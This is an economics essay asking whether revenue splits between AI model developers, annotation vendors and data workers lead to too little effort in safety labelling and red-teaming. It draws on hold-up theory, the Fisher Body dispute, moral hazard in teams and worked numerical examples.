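# Do revenue splits in the AI supply chain underfund data labelling and red-teaming?

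## The supply chain and the claim to be tested

An AI supply chain is the network of organisations whose work goes into building and selling an AI system. Few companies now do the whole job alone. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes the usual process, in which a company trains a general-purpose model on a very large dataset, and that company or another adapts the model into a tool for a single trade, such as an app that summarises medical appointments. Chip makers, cloud companies, investors and firms that sell labelled data or run tests support this work. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls one organisation upstream of another when its inputs materially enable the other's AI work, and calls the recipient downstream. The terms are relative, so a model developer (a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that trains a general-purpose model) is downstream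 of the people who label its data and upstream of the companies that build applications on the model.

Much of the work meant to keep AI models safe happens upstream of the model developer. People label harmful text, grade a model's answers and try to provoke it into dangerous behaviour, and many of them work several contracts away from the customer whose money ultimately pays for the work. Economists have long worried that, in arrangements like this, someone who keeps only part of the return on an effort has reason to put in less of it. For AI, the worry would be that the way money is divided along the chain leads to too little care in labelling and red-teaming, which makes models less safe. This argument is plausible, but it combines several claims, and separating them requires knowing who pays whom, and for what.

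### From a law firm to a lawyer

Legal software provides an example of the supply chain in which nearly every step has a named company. Law firms and companies' legal departments pay Harvey, which sells AI tools for legal work. *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports a cofounder's statement that Harvey's annual recurring revenue now exceeds $400 million. Harvey drafts documents with GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets one company's software call another company's model. OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the arrangement but gives no price.

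OpenAI, for its part, buys from annotation vendors: companies that sell labelled data, graded answers or test tasks to model developers and hire people to make them. Mercor is one. It has told potential investors that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its top customers, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. At the far end is the data worker, the person who actually writes, labels, ranks or grades the material. Some of these are lawyers, whom platforms such as Mercor place with model developers, as PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relates from a Bloomberg report. So a lawyer's firm pays at one end of the path and another lawyer collects at the other. (The path joins up separate documents, none of which puts a particular lawyer on a particular OpenAI project.)

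Work moves down the path and money moves up it, but at different times. The lawyer is paid an hourly fee for grading answers before anyone has bought a memo drafted by the finished model. At that point, nobody knows how much the grading will add to sales, and the lawyer never deals with the law firm. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the participants in AI supply chains into six roles. It counts firms with data-labelling tools among the intermediaries, which typically have no direct contact with end users. Such a firm has to ask the next company down the path if it wants more money.

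Model developers can also spend money on testing. An external evaluator is an organisation or person outside the developer who tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. On this path, an evaluator would be in roughly the same position as Mercor, upstream of OpenAI and not visible to the law firm.

A chain is a simplification. Cen and colleagues prefer to speak of a network, because feedback loops are common and the same company can have several roles. Mercor now sells to application companies and large enterprises as well as to model developers, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, by its chief executive, Foody (2026). Harvey has begun to run its own model. Upstream companies can also be large. The Information put Mercor's gross revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, more than Harvey's subscriptions bring in over a year, although Mercor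 serves many developers and passes much of the money on to its contractors.

### What data workers and red-teamers do

After its first round of training, a language model tends to reproduce what was in its training text, including harmful and biased passages. Developers usually correct this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reviews. Data workers compare several answers to the same request and rank them against a set of criteria. In the standard version, the developer then trains a second model to predict those rankings and adjusts the language model so that the second model scores its answers highly. If data workers regularly fail to mark down dangerous answers, the language model learns to produce more of them.

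Some of this work bears directly on safety. A data worker may judge whether a model was right to refuse a request about poisons, label passages as hateful to train a filter, or write the criteria that other people or models will use to score answers. For *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark of AI risk across languages and cultures, bilingual annotators graded each response on separate scales for safety and cultural appropriateness. Vendors supplied some of the annotators, and regional partners recruited volunteers for Taiwan, Pakistan and Bangladesh.

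Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to American war games in which some of the military's own people played the enemy. According to the paper, red-teamers include salaried staff, outside experts, security firms, volunteers at a hacking conference, and crowdworkers who come through vendors, often overseas. In one early project, Anthropic had several hundred untrained crowdworkers provoke a chatbot and then assess its responses for harmful content. Testing for dangerous abilities is a related job that examines how a model could help somebody build a weapon, regardless of how it behaves in ordinary conversation. *AURA* (2024), a study of people who do data labelling, content moderation and red-teaming, treats all three as "content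 work" and describes the roles as blurring into each other.

Much upstream work has little to do with safety. The Information describes people answering doctoral-level science questions, including one about methods for testing genetic variants, so that OpenAI's models could better handle similar questions from customers. Such work mainly raises capability. Foody writes that model developers want models that do "economically valuable work", and the announcement does not mention safety.

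The dividing line is between tasks, and one person can work on both sides of it in an afternoon. A lawyer who corrects a draft contract is raising a model's capability, and an hour later the same lawyer may be judging whether a model should help a client hide assets from a court. So nobody can infer the pay for judging refusals from the pay for correcting contracts, even when the same vendor sells both.

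### Complementary inputs, noncontractible effort, specific investments

The economic argument needs upstream work to have certain properties, and each has a fairly exact definition.

Two inputs are complements when having more of one makes an extra unit of the other worth more. If *V* is the total value that two parties produce together, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are their inputs, this means that ∂²*V*/∂*x*₁∂*x*₂ > 0. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, use a slightly weaker condition in their model of investment, in which this quantity is never negative. Careful grading of refusals plausibly complements a developer's spending on computing power, because the grading matters more when the model can do more damage. Inputs are substitutes when having more of one makes an extra unit of the other worth less. For example, an automatic grader that catches most bad answers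 reduces the value of another hour of human grading. It isn't always obvious which case applies, as with *Pluralis v0.1*, which used an automated evaluator alongside its human annotators.

Effort is noncontractible when a contract cannot specify it and a court could not verify it. The partner may still see that the effort was poor. Hart and Moore assume so, and the only problem in their model is that nobody can prove it to a judge. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the economics prize that Hart shared with Bengt Holmström, gives the example of a researcher whose job is to develop a new technology. It may be impossible to describe the innovation beforehand or to verify its quality afterwards.

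Red-teaming looks a lot like that. A client can write two hundred hours of probing or five hundred documented attempts into a contract, but not an attack that nobody has thought of yet. Labelling has the same problem to a lesser degree. Anyone can count labels, and a second worker can check a sample, but it is hard to see how much attention went into a borderline example. Participants in the *AURA* study complained that other people don't notice red-teaming until a model produces something harmful.

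An investment is relationship-specific when it is worth much more with one partner than with any other. The weeks a vendor spends training staff in one developer's confidential rules on refusals are probably relationship-specific, since a rival developer with different rules would pay little for that knowledge. A law degree is not, because a lawyer can use it with other employers. Relationship-specific investments allow hold-up, in which one side uses the other's sunk investment to renegotiate terms in its own favour. A firm that expects hold-up has less reason to invest.

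### Four links

The claim that the division of money makes AI less safe has four links, and all four have to hold.

1. Upstream parties receive a small share of the value they help to create. This may look too obvious to need testing, but the market has changed. gadallon, in *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*, contrasts early data firms, which hired crowdworkers in developing countries for pennies, with the large sums that Mercor pays skilled American professionals. Even a high hourly rate could be a small share if the work adds a great deal of value, so a wage alone cannot settle the matter in either direction.

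2. Their reward depends on that share. If a data worker earns a flat hourly rate, somebody's percentage further down the chain could double without changing that worker's pay by a cent. An unpaid volunteer has no monetary share to lose. The link might still hold in a roundabout way, if careful work today brings better rates or more projects later.

3. A small reward lowers the effort that contracts cannot specify. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites studies in which a switch to piece rates raised output, but the workers were at an auto glass company and a tree-planting firm, where anybody can count the results. Professional pride might keep effort up where nobody can count. So might the fear of losing the next contract, or a developer's spot checks, which would mean that the effort was less noncontractible than it looked.

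4. The lost effort makes models less safe. A developer can buy three labels for each example and go with the majority, or catch the errors in-house. Or the lost effort may all have been in capability work. Direct evidence here is thin. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), there is good documentation of psychological strain among people in content moderation and safety labelling, but whether anything similar systematically affected the preference rankings used in RLHF remains open. Strain is not the same thing as low pay, though anyone who blames low pay has the same gap to close.

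Even if one step in the argument fails, safety work could still be underfunded. Model developers might pay too little because the sellers have few alternatives, because good work is hard to tell from bad, or because the harm from an unsafe model falls on people outside the contracts. Each explanation calls for a different remedy.

### Three meanings of "share"

So far, the word "share" has been used in more than one sense. Suppose an annotation vendor could have a second person check every label on a batch of refusals. With invented numbers, the check would cost the vendor $30 and add $100 to what the model developer eventually earns, so the two companies together would be $70 better off. Whether the vendor does the check depends on which kind of share it has.

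A revenue share is a percentage of sales revenue that a contract fixes in advance for one party. With a 20% share, the vendor gets back only $20 of the $30 it would spend on checking, so it skips the checking. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences recalls Adam Smith's argument that sharecropping, an old example of this problem, gives tenants too little incentive to improve the land. But Harvey does not seem to pay a percentage of its sales to the developers whose models it rents. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Стартапы устали платить за чужой ИИ*, reports that growing consumption of tokens, the fragments of text by which developers meter usage, pushed Harvey's gross margin below zero. Heavier use by Harvey's customers could have done that if Harvey was billed for usage, but not if it simply owed a fixed percentage of its sales.

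A bargaining share is the part of the joint gain that a party obtains by negotiation after its costs are sunk. It need not appear in any contract. If the vendor and the developer split the extra $100 equally, the vendor gets $50 and the checking was worthwhile; if the vendor's position is weak and it gets a quarter, it loses $5. Hart and Moore's model uses this kind of share. They rule out agreements to share revenue or investment costs, partly because a party that can later threaten not to trade can reopen the division whatever the earlier agreement was. Their result therefore should not be cited as a finding about contractual percentages.

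The labour share of vendor revenue is the part of what the model developer pays a vendor that reaches the workers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) puts the contractors' share at about two thirds for Mercor. This is an accounting ratio, wages divided by revenue, and it doesn't show how much of an additional dollar would reach workers. A data worker on a flat hourly rate who takes extra care over the refusal labels gets none of the $100, whether the labour share is two thirds or one tenth. The ratio also depends heavily on the denominator, since two thirds of a vendor's fee can be a very small fraction of what the developer goes on to earn from the model.

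## How hold-up discourages investment

The vendor that skipped a worthwhile $30 check because it expected too small a bargaining share was responding to the threat of hold-up. *The holdup game* (2020) traces the modern use of this term to a 1976 article by Victor Goldberg. Once one party has made a relationship-specific investment, it depends on its partner. The partner can then demand better terms, and the investor will accept them as long as leaving would cost more. An investor who foresees this invests less at the start, even if the partner never makes the demand.

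### A press with one good customer

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives a numerical example of hold-up. A publisher agrees to pay the owner of a printing press $5,500 a day. The press has an operating cost of $1,500 a day and a fixed cost of $4,000 a day, so the owner just breaks even. Once the press is in place, the only other interested publisher would pay at most $3,500, and moving the press elsewhere would bring in $1,000. The first publisher can then claim that business is bad and cut its payment to slightly more than $3,500. The owner will accept, because the owner bears the $4,000 fixed cost either way. A payment of $3,500 still leaves $2,000 after operating costs, which is more than moving the press would bring in.

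Klein and colleagues call the $2,000 gap between the two publishers' payments an appropriable quasi-rent, and they distinguish it from monopoly profit. Dozens of publishers might have competed for the press before the owner installed it. The dependence comes from the installation, so hold-up can occur in a market that looked perfectly competitive on the day the parties signed. It can also go in the other direction. If a newspaper has no other way to print tonight's edition, the press owner can invent a breakdown and ask for more, and the publisher would have trouble proving the lie. (Nothing in the example establishes that annotation vendors are this dependent on a single developer.)

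Let *V* be the value an investment creates, *c* its cost and *s* the share of that value the investor gets through bargaining. The investment is worth making whenever *V* > *c*, but the investor makes it only if *sV* > *c*. With a half share, a project has to return more than twice its cost before the investor will fund it.

Most investment is a matter of degree, so suppose the investor chooses an amount *x* that creates value *V*(*x*) at cost *C*(*x*). The two parties together do best where the last unit adds as much value as it costs:

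*V*′(*x*) = *C*′(*x*)

The investor, who keeps only the share *s*, stops where

*sV*′(*x*) = *C*′(*x*)

An investor who pays the full cost but gets only part of the value stops too soon if each extra unit costs more than the last and is worth no more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each hour of staff training is worth $100 to a vendor and a developer together, and that *x* hours cost 5*x*² dollars. The efficient amount is ten hours, for a joint gain of $500. If the vendor pays for the training and gets half the value, it stops at five hours, and the joint gain falls to $375. If it gets a third, it stops at three hours and twenty minutes, and the joint gain is about $278.

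These conditions treat the investment as worthless outside the relationship. If the investor could earn *W*(*x*) without the partner, and the partner's own fallback doesn't depend on *x*, the investor stops where

*sV*′(*x*) + (1 − *s*)*W*′(*x*) = *C*′(*x*)

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, derive a condition of this kind with half the weight on each term. They remark that this is odd, because the parties in their model always reach a deal, yet the outcome without a deal gets half the weight in the investment decision. The condition also shows why specificity matters. If training is worth as much to a rival developer as to the present one, *W*′ equals *V*′ and the underinvestment disappears.

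These formulas depend only on the return on an additional unit of investment, so even paying the vendor a million dollars on signing would not persuade it to do the $30 check.

### The chef, the skipper and the tycoon

Hart and Moore's 1990 paper opens with an example that adds another party. A chef on a luxury yacht can learn a special cuisine at a personal cost of 100. His dinners would then be worth 240 to a tycoon, the only available customer. There are no other yachts nearby, so the skill has no other use, and the parties cannot write a long-term contract. If the chef learned the cuisine, the parties would together gain 140.

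If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef, once he has learned the cuisine, needs the skipper's permission to use the galley and the tycoon's willingness to pay. The three would split the 240 equally, giving the chef 80. That is less than the 100 it costs him to learn, so he never does. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper has no bargaining power, because plenty of other people can steer it. The chef and the tycoon split the 240 equally, so the chef gets 120 and learns the cuisine. He would also get 120, and learn, if he owned the yacht himself.

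Hart and Moore's general model divides the gain by the Shapley value, which credits each party with the value that his or her arrival adds, averaged over every possible order of arrival. If dinner requires all three parties, the last to arrive adds all the value. Each has a one-in-three chance of being last, so each gets a third of the gain. If dinner requires only two, each of those two gets half.

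So each additional indispensable party weakens the incentive to invest. With *n* such parties the chef gets 240/*n*, which covers his costs when there are two but not when there are three. The only parties that count are those who can block the gain after someone has paid to create it. The skipper is aboard in both versions, but he reduces the chef's return only when he can keep the chef out of the galley. A long supply chain therefore doesn't prove that incentives are weak. A payment processor between a vendor and its data workers adds a link, but if the vendor could replace it immediately, it doesn't reduce anyone's return on careful work.

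Underinvestment by one party can also lead others to invest less. Hart and Moore prove that everyone invests less than the efficient amount under their weak form of complementarity. If labelling and computing power are complements, poor labelling gives the developer less reason to invest.

If the skipper can also invest, the best owner of the yacht is the tycoon, even though he invests nothing himself. Suppose the skipper can learn the history of the local islands, which costs him 100 and adds another 240 to the tycoon's enjoyment. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef and the skipper each need only him, so each expects 120 and both invest. If the chef owns it, the skipper needs both the chef and the tycoon, so he expects only 80, which is less than his cost of 100, and he doesn't invest.

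Hart and Moore then divide the yacht in their example into a galley and a hull, each useless without the other. In this version, other customers can replace the tycoon, and the tycoon too can make an investment worth 240. The table shows what each person would receive from his own investment.

| Ownership | Chef | Skipper | Tycoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef owns the galley, skipper owns the hull | 120 | 120 | 80 |
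| Chef owns both | 240 | 120 | 120 |

Giving the chef both pieces strengthens two people's incentives without weakening anyone's. In general, strictly complementary assets, meaning assets that are unproductive unless used together, should have the same owner. This result concerns things that an owner can keep others from using. Careful labelling can be a complementary input to computing power without being such an asset, so it would be a stretch to conclude that developers should buy their annotation vendors.

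The 80 and the 120 are bargaining shares, not revenue shares. Hart and Moore exclude advance profit-sharing both because it might be renegotiated and because revenue may be unverifiable, since whoever controls it can take it as perks or keep it out of the accounts. A share that a contract fixes in advance needs a separate analysis.

### What ownership changes

The yacht example builds on Grossman and Hart's definition of ownership as the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. Suppose a publisher has ordered a fixed number of copies from a printer, the book sells well, and the contract doesn't cover reprints. Whoever owns the press decides whether to print more. The owner is in a stronger position if talks fail, and so gets a larger share of the gain and has more reason to invest. This leaves a smaller share for the other party, who invests less.

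A merger doesn't eliminate hold-up. If a developer buys its vendor, the developer has more incentive to invest, but the vendor's managers have less. Grossman and Hart even allow for owners who invest too much. They conclude that one side should have control if its effort matters much more than the other's, and that the firms should stay separate if both sides' efforts matter.

Grossman and Hart's evidence comes from American insurance. An agent who serves customers well makes them more likely to renew, but if the insurance company owns the client list, it can raise its prices, drive the customers away and cost the agent the renewal commissions. The theory therefore predicts that agents will own the list where renewals depend heavily on their service. Consistent with this, agents who own their lists brought in about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance, where most policies are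 short-term, and about 12% in life insurance. But these figures don't measure how much effort anyone withheld, and Grossman and Hart discuss a competing explanation based on who pays for advertising.

They also mention a limit to what ownership can achieve, which matters a great deal for red-teaming. A client who buys a law firm with only one lawyer may be no better able to get a special service out of that lawyer than before, because owning the firm doesn't give the client control of what the lawyer knows. A red-teamer's ingenuity is just as hard to acquire by buying the firm they work for.

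### What a contract can repair

The theory's weakest assumption so far is that the parties have no useful contract. Edlin and Reichelstein (1996), in *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment*, show that a fairly simple contract can restore the incentive to invest, even if it doesn't mention the investment and the parties can renegotiate it.

Suppose a developer will need either 50 or 150 batches of labels, with equal probability. Its vendor can build a tool that cuts the cost of each batch by $10, saving $1,000 on average. If they have no contract and split the savings equally, the vendor keeps an average of $500, so it won't build the tool if it costs $700.

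Now suppose they sign an enforceable contract for 100 batches at a fixed price. If the developer needs only 50, the vendor can still insist on delivering 100, and the tool makes that threat $1,000 more profitable. After they renegotiate down to 50, the tool has earned the vendor $750 but saved only $500. If the developer needs 150, the vendor keeps the full saving on the first 100 batches and half the saving on the rest, which gives it $1,250 of the $1,500 saved. The overpayment and the underpayment cancel out, so the vendor expects the full $1,000 and builds the tool. Edlin and Reichelstein call the overpayment a breach subsidy and the underpayment a holdup tax.

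When only one party invests, a contract for a well-chosen quantity keeps hold-up from discouraging that investment, whether courts order performance or award damages for lost profits. When both invest, damages generally don't solve the problem, but an order to perform still can if the parties split renegotiation gains in constant proportions and their costs and values meet a technical condition.

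The tool lowers the vendor's own costs, but careful labelling mostly benefits the developer, and this changes the result. Suppose extra care makes each batch worth $10 more to the developer. If talks break down, the vendor still delivers 100 batches at the fixed price, so the developer gets the improvement on those batches for free. When the developer needs 150 batches, the vendor gains $250 from its care by bargaining over the last 50. When the developer needs only 50, the vendor loses $250, because unwanted batches are less of a burden when they are well labelled, and the developer will pay less to avoid taking them. On average the vendor gains nothing from its care, whereas with no contract it would expect to gain $500.

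Hausch and Che (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, prove that if an investment directly benefits the investor's partner, and the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate, a contract signed in advance does no better than negotiating afterwards. Checking refusal labels is an investment of this sort, so the best-known contractual remedy for hold-up is a poor fit for safety work. However, Vercammen, in *Cooperative Investment and the Value of Contracting with Transaction Costs*, finds that contracts are generally valuable in the same setting under a different assumption about what the buyer and seller know.

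Theorists have also proposed cleverer arrangements. A contract could let the investor make a take-it-or-leave-it offer shortly before a deadline, or it could have the seller announce its costs and let the buyer challenge the figure, with large fines payable to a third party. In *Incomplete Contracts and Ownership* (2007), Hart and Moore observe that such mechanisms would solve the problem if their model were accurate, but that people don't use them. They take this as a sign that the model may be missing something important. They also concede that investments no contract can specify are, almost by definition, hard to measure.

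Hart and Moore's "Contracts as Reference Points" offers an alternative model that doesn't rely on relationship-specific investment. Each party judges what it deserves by the contract, and a party that feels short-changed does a perfunctory job instead of a good one, which the paper calls shading. Shading reduces effort after a disappointing deal, whereas hold-up reduces it beforehand. A data worker who resents the hourly rate could shade without having invested in anything specific to one developer, so careless work by poorly paid people would not be evidence of hold-up.

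### The restraint of future business

Businesses also restrain one another without going to court. Klein and colleagues argued in 1978 that a firm will not cheat a partner if the present value of future profits from dealing honestly exceeds the one-time gain from cheating. They noted that this deterrent fails if both sides know which deal will be the last, unless one of them has a reputation to protect with other customers.

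The longest example in *The boundaries of the firm revisited* (Holmstrom and Roberts, 1998) is Japanese car manufacturing. Suppliers there designed parts for a single carmaker and owned the dies for making them, which should have left them badly exposed to hold-up. Their contracts were short and vague and didn't fix prices. Yet over eleven years only three of roughly 150 firms left the association of Toyota's main suppliers. The carmakers rated each supplier's quality, cost reductions and cooperation, and gave more business to those that did well. If a carmaker abused one supplier, the association made sure the others heard about it.

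This is strong evidence that large specific investments can survive without a merger or a detailed contract. But the carmakers had few suppliers, dealt with them constantly and could inspect what they delivered. A vendor that expects years of orders has a reason to check its refusal labels even at a small loss today, but that reason is much weaker if the developer can never tell whether it did.

### The dispute over Fisher Body

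For decades the standard real-world example of hold-up was Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors. In 1919 the two companies signed a ten-year contract under which General Motors would buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher at cost plus 17.6%. In Klein and colleagues' account, demand for closed cars then soared, the formula became very profitable for Fisher, and Fisher refused to put its plants next to General Motors' assembly lines. General Motors found this intolerable and absorbed Fisher in 1926.

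Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, reviewed the records and concluded that no hold-up had taken place. General Motors already owned 60% of Fisher and was buying the rest. Fisher built its new body plants of 1922 and 1923 near General Motors plants in several cities. The brothers who ran Fisher also held senior posts at General Motors, so it is hard to believe they would have sabotaged it.

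Klein (2000), in *Fisher—General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, accepted the point about location for the years up to 1924 and counted 12 of 14 plants near General Motors facilities. He placed the hold-up in 1925, when demand jumped and Fisher would not build at Flint. Freeland, in *Creating Holdup Through Vertical Integration*, attributed the merger to fears that the Fisher brothers would leave and to trouble financing new plants. He argued that the brothers held up General Motors only after they had become its employees. Roider (2006), in *Fisher Body revisited*, built a model that fits the contracts and supports Klein's view that rising demand was important, but fitting one case after the fact is weak evidence.

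In his next reply, as *Klein v. Coase III* (2007) summarises it, Coase essentially accused Klein of making up the story to suit the theory. Klein then argued in *Asset specificity and holdups* (2009) that the hold-up began in 1922. By his account, Fisher threatened not to build beside the assembly lines, got General Motors to pay for half of the additional investment, and went on charging under the old formula. Fisher gained money this way, but the plants were still built where they should have been. He thought only the quarrel over Flint in 1925 and 1926 caused any real waste.

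Even on Klein's side of the dispute, then, the classic case is mostly about who got the money. Fisher, the supplier, squeezed its customer, General Motors, whereas the worry in data labelling is that customers will squeeze suppliers. The 1919 contract had protected Fisher from that danger by obliging General Motors to keep buying.

One detail does resemble the theory's prediction. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, testified that Fisher was unwilling to put its own capital into plants beside the assembly lines, and General Motors financed at least some of them. In the early 1930s, businessmen had told Coase about the same remedy, in which the customer buys the specialised equipment and leaves it in the supplier's factory. This works because both companies can see whether the equipment is there. A model developer can likewise pay for a vendor's training course, but it has no comparable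 way to pay for the care a data worker takes over a borderline refusal.

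## How a fixed revenue share weakens effort on both sides

A model developer that cannot pay directly for careful grading could promise its annotation vendor a percentage of the revenue from the finished model. The vendor would then gain from any care that raised sales, even care that nobody could see. If a court would enforce this contract and neither company could reopen it, hold-up would not be a worry. But every percentage point given to the vendor would still reduce the developer's reward for its own effort, which matters too.

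### Why the shares cannot all be large enough

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that a team whose members divide all of its output among themselves will not put in the efficient effort if they can observe only the total output. The short argument applies the two conditions from the hold-up problem to each member. Let *x* be the value of the team's output, and let *v*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ) be what it costs member *i* to supply effort *a*ᵢ. The efficient effort again satisfies

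∂*x*/∂*a*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ′(*a*ᵢ)

but a member whose pay rises by *s*ᵢ′ when output rises by a dollar stops where

*s*ᵢ′ × ∂*x*/∂*a*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ′(*a*ᵢ)

The two conditions agree only if *s*ᵢ′ = 1, meaning that each member keeps all of each additional dollar. Since the members split that dollar, their fractions must add up to one, so two or more of them cannot all equal one.

Border (2004), in notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, calls this argument a "fake proof" because it covers only smooth sharing rules. A contract could instead cut pay sharply if output falls even slightly short. The full proof rules out this kind of contract too. Suppose one of two partners slacks off a little and output falls by a dollar. Near the efficient level, this saves the slacker about a dollar's worth of effort, so preventing it requires cutting the slacker's pay by at least that much. Nobody knows which partner slacked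 off, so both must take the cut. That requires two dollars of pay cuts, but the partners divide all the output between them, so their combined pay falls by only the one dollar that was lost.

One possible fix is to bring in an outside investor who takes the revenue when it falls short of a target. Suppose the efficient plan has two companies spending $25 million each to produce $100 million in revenue. A contract could pay each company $40 million if revenue reaches $100 million and nothing if it doesn't, with the rest going to the investor. Each company then makes $15 million by doing its part and gets nothing back if it cuts corners. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) points out that after a shortfall, the two companies would rather cancel the contract and split the revenue between themselves. The investor would refuse, but it also has reason to hope for a shortfall because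 it would collect all the revenue. AI sales also depend on what rivals release, so this contract could leave a careful vendor with nothing because a competitor's product sold well.

The theorem has exceptions. Rasmusen shows that random punishments can work if team members are risk-averse enough. Legros and Matthews (1992), in *Efficient and Nearly Efficient Partnerships*, prove that a partnership can be fully efficient when its inputs are perfect complements, meaning each is useless without a matching amount of the other. Suppose each batch of labels needs exactly one block of computing time, each costs $1, and the last pair worth producing adds $2 to revenue. With an equal split, a company that holds back its half of that pair saves $1 but loses $1 of revenue, so it gains nothing. However, labels and computing time are not perfect complements, because a developer can train a model on fewer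 labels and get a somewhat worse model.

### When both sides have to work

Economists use the term moral hazard for the problem of motivating effort that nobody can observe or enforce. If only one party's effort matters, a simple solution is to sell that party the whole business for a fixed price. *The Role of Residual Claims and Self-Enforcement in Franchise Contracting* (Lafontaine and Raynaud, 2002) applies this to franchisees, who run shops under a chain's brand. A franchisee who has paid a fixed price keeps every additional dollar of sales and therefore works the efficient amount.

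Most franchisees pay the chain a percentage of revenue, normally 6 to 10% including advertising fees. One explanation is double-sided moral hazard. The chain has to look after the brand, and it would have little reason to do so if it had already collected all its money.

In Lafontaine and Raynaud's version, apart from chance, sales are *k*₁*e*₁ + *k*₂*e*₂, where *e*₁ is the franchisee's effort, *e*₂ is the chain's, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ measure how much each matters. Each side's effort costs it half the square of the amount supplied. If the chain gets a fraction *r* of sales, the franchisee chooses *e*₁ = (1 − *r*)*k*₁ and the chain chooses *e*₂ = *rk*₂. The fraction that maximises their joint profit is

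*r* = *k*₂² / (*k*₁² + *k*₂²)

If both efforts matter equally, they should split sales equally. If the franchisee's effort matters three times as much, the chain should get 10%, the top of the normal range. Lafontaine and Raynaud report that studies of franchising support the basic prediction that chains get a higher percentage where their own effort matters more and a lower one where the franchisee's does. The studies don't support a rival theory's prediction that the percentage rises with risk.

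Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine (1995), in *Double-Sided Moral Hazard and the Nature of Share Contracts*, show that a flat percentage can be as good as any more complicated contract. Carroll and Bolte (2023), in *Robust contracting under double moral hazard*, explain why. In the 1995 model, the two parties' efforts affect output only through a single combined quantity. For any complicated contract, some flat percentage therefore gives each party the same marginal incentives as that contract would. The same reasoning also works for many contracts that aren't flat percentages, and it can fail if the two efforts affect output separately.

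Carroll and Bolte offer a different defence of fixed shares. Suppose a contract gives one party a quarter of output, and that party is known to have some way of making at least $1,000 under it. Then the other party will receive at least $3,000 on average, before its own costs, even if nobody knows what the first party will do. This guarantee is attractive when one side's work is as hard to describe as red-teaming. But Holmstrom's theorem still applies in both papers, so even the best percentage leaves both sides doing too little.

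### A vendor and a developer with invented numbers

A small example shows how much this can cost. An annotation vendor spends *x* on careful labelling, and a developer spends *y* on everything else that makes the model sell, both in millions of dollars. The numbers are invented, as is the formula for revenue:

*R* = 20 × ⁴√(*xy*)

The inputs are complements with diminishing returns. If either company spends 10% more, revenue rises by about 2.4%. A single owner of both companies would spend $25 million on each input, take in $100 million and make a profit of $50 million.

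Now let the vendor get a share *s* of revenue and the developer the rest, with each company paying its own costs. The vendor stops spending when its last dollar brings back exactly one dollar, at *x* = *sR*/4. The developer stops at *y* = (1 − *s*)*R*/4. Putting these amounts back into the formula gives

*R* = 100√(*s*(1 − *s*))

| Vendor's share | Revenue | Vendor spends | Developer spends | Joint profit | Developer's profit |
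|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single owner | 100 | 25 | 25 | 50 | – |
| 50% | 50 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 37.5 | 18.8 |
| 25% | 43.3 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 32.5 | 24.4 |
| 10% | 30 | 0.75 | 6.75 | 22.5 | 20.3 |

Even an equal split, the best one here for joint profit, halves revenue because each company spends only a quarter of the efficient amount. If the developer still spent $25 million, the vendor would spend about $9.9 million. It spends only $6.25 million because the developer also spends less, which makes labelling less valuable.

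The same feedback makes lopsided splits expensive. When the vendor's share falls from 50% to 10%, the developer's share rises from 50% to 90%, yet it spends only half a million dollars more, because having so little careful labelling makes its own spending less productive. By contrast, in Lafontaine and Raynaud's formula, which adds the two efforts together, expected sales would be the same at every split if both efforts mattered equally. Acemoglu, Antras and Helpman (2005), in *Contracts and the Division of Labor*, likewise find that incomplete contracts do more damage when inputs are more complementary, although the suppliers in their model bargain over the proceeds instead of receiving fixed percentages.

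### The share a buyer would choose

One might expect a powerful developer to push the vendor's share as low as it can. In this example, that would be a mistake. With no share the vendor spends nothing on care, and there is no revenue to keep. After paying its own costs, the developer makes

75(1 − *s*)√(*s*(1 − *s*))

which is highest at *s* = 0.25. Its profit is then $24.4 million, against $20.3 million if it gives the vendor only 10%. So a developer that could dictate the share would still pay a quarter of its revenue to the vendor, purely out of self-interest.

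The quarter comes from the fourth root in the revenue formula. More generally, let revenue be *R* = *Kx*ᵃ*y*ᵇ, where *K* is a constant and *a* and *b* are positive and add up to less than one. If upstream spending rises by 1%, revenue rises by about *a*%, so *a* measures how responsive revenue is to the upstream input. By the same steps as before, the developer's profit rises and falls with *s*ᵃ(1 − *s*)¹⁻ᵃ, which is highest when *s* = *a*. The developer's preferred share therefore equals the responsiveness of revenue to the upstream input and does not depend on *b*, the exponent on the developer's own input.

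*Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (2024) contains a closely related result for the case where only one party makes an effort. If doubling every effort multiplies the cost by 2ᵏ, the buyer's best flat rate is 1/*k* of what the effort is worth. For example, when cost rises with the square of effort, the best rate is half of what the effort is worth.

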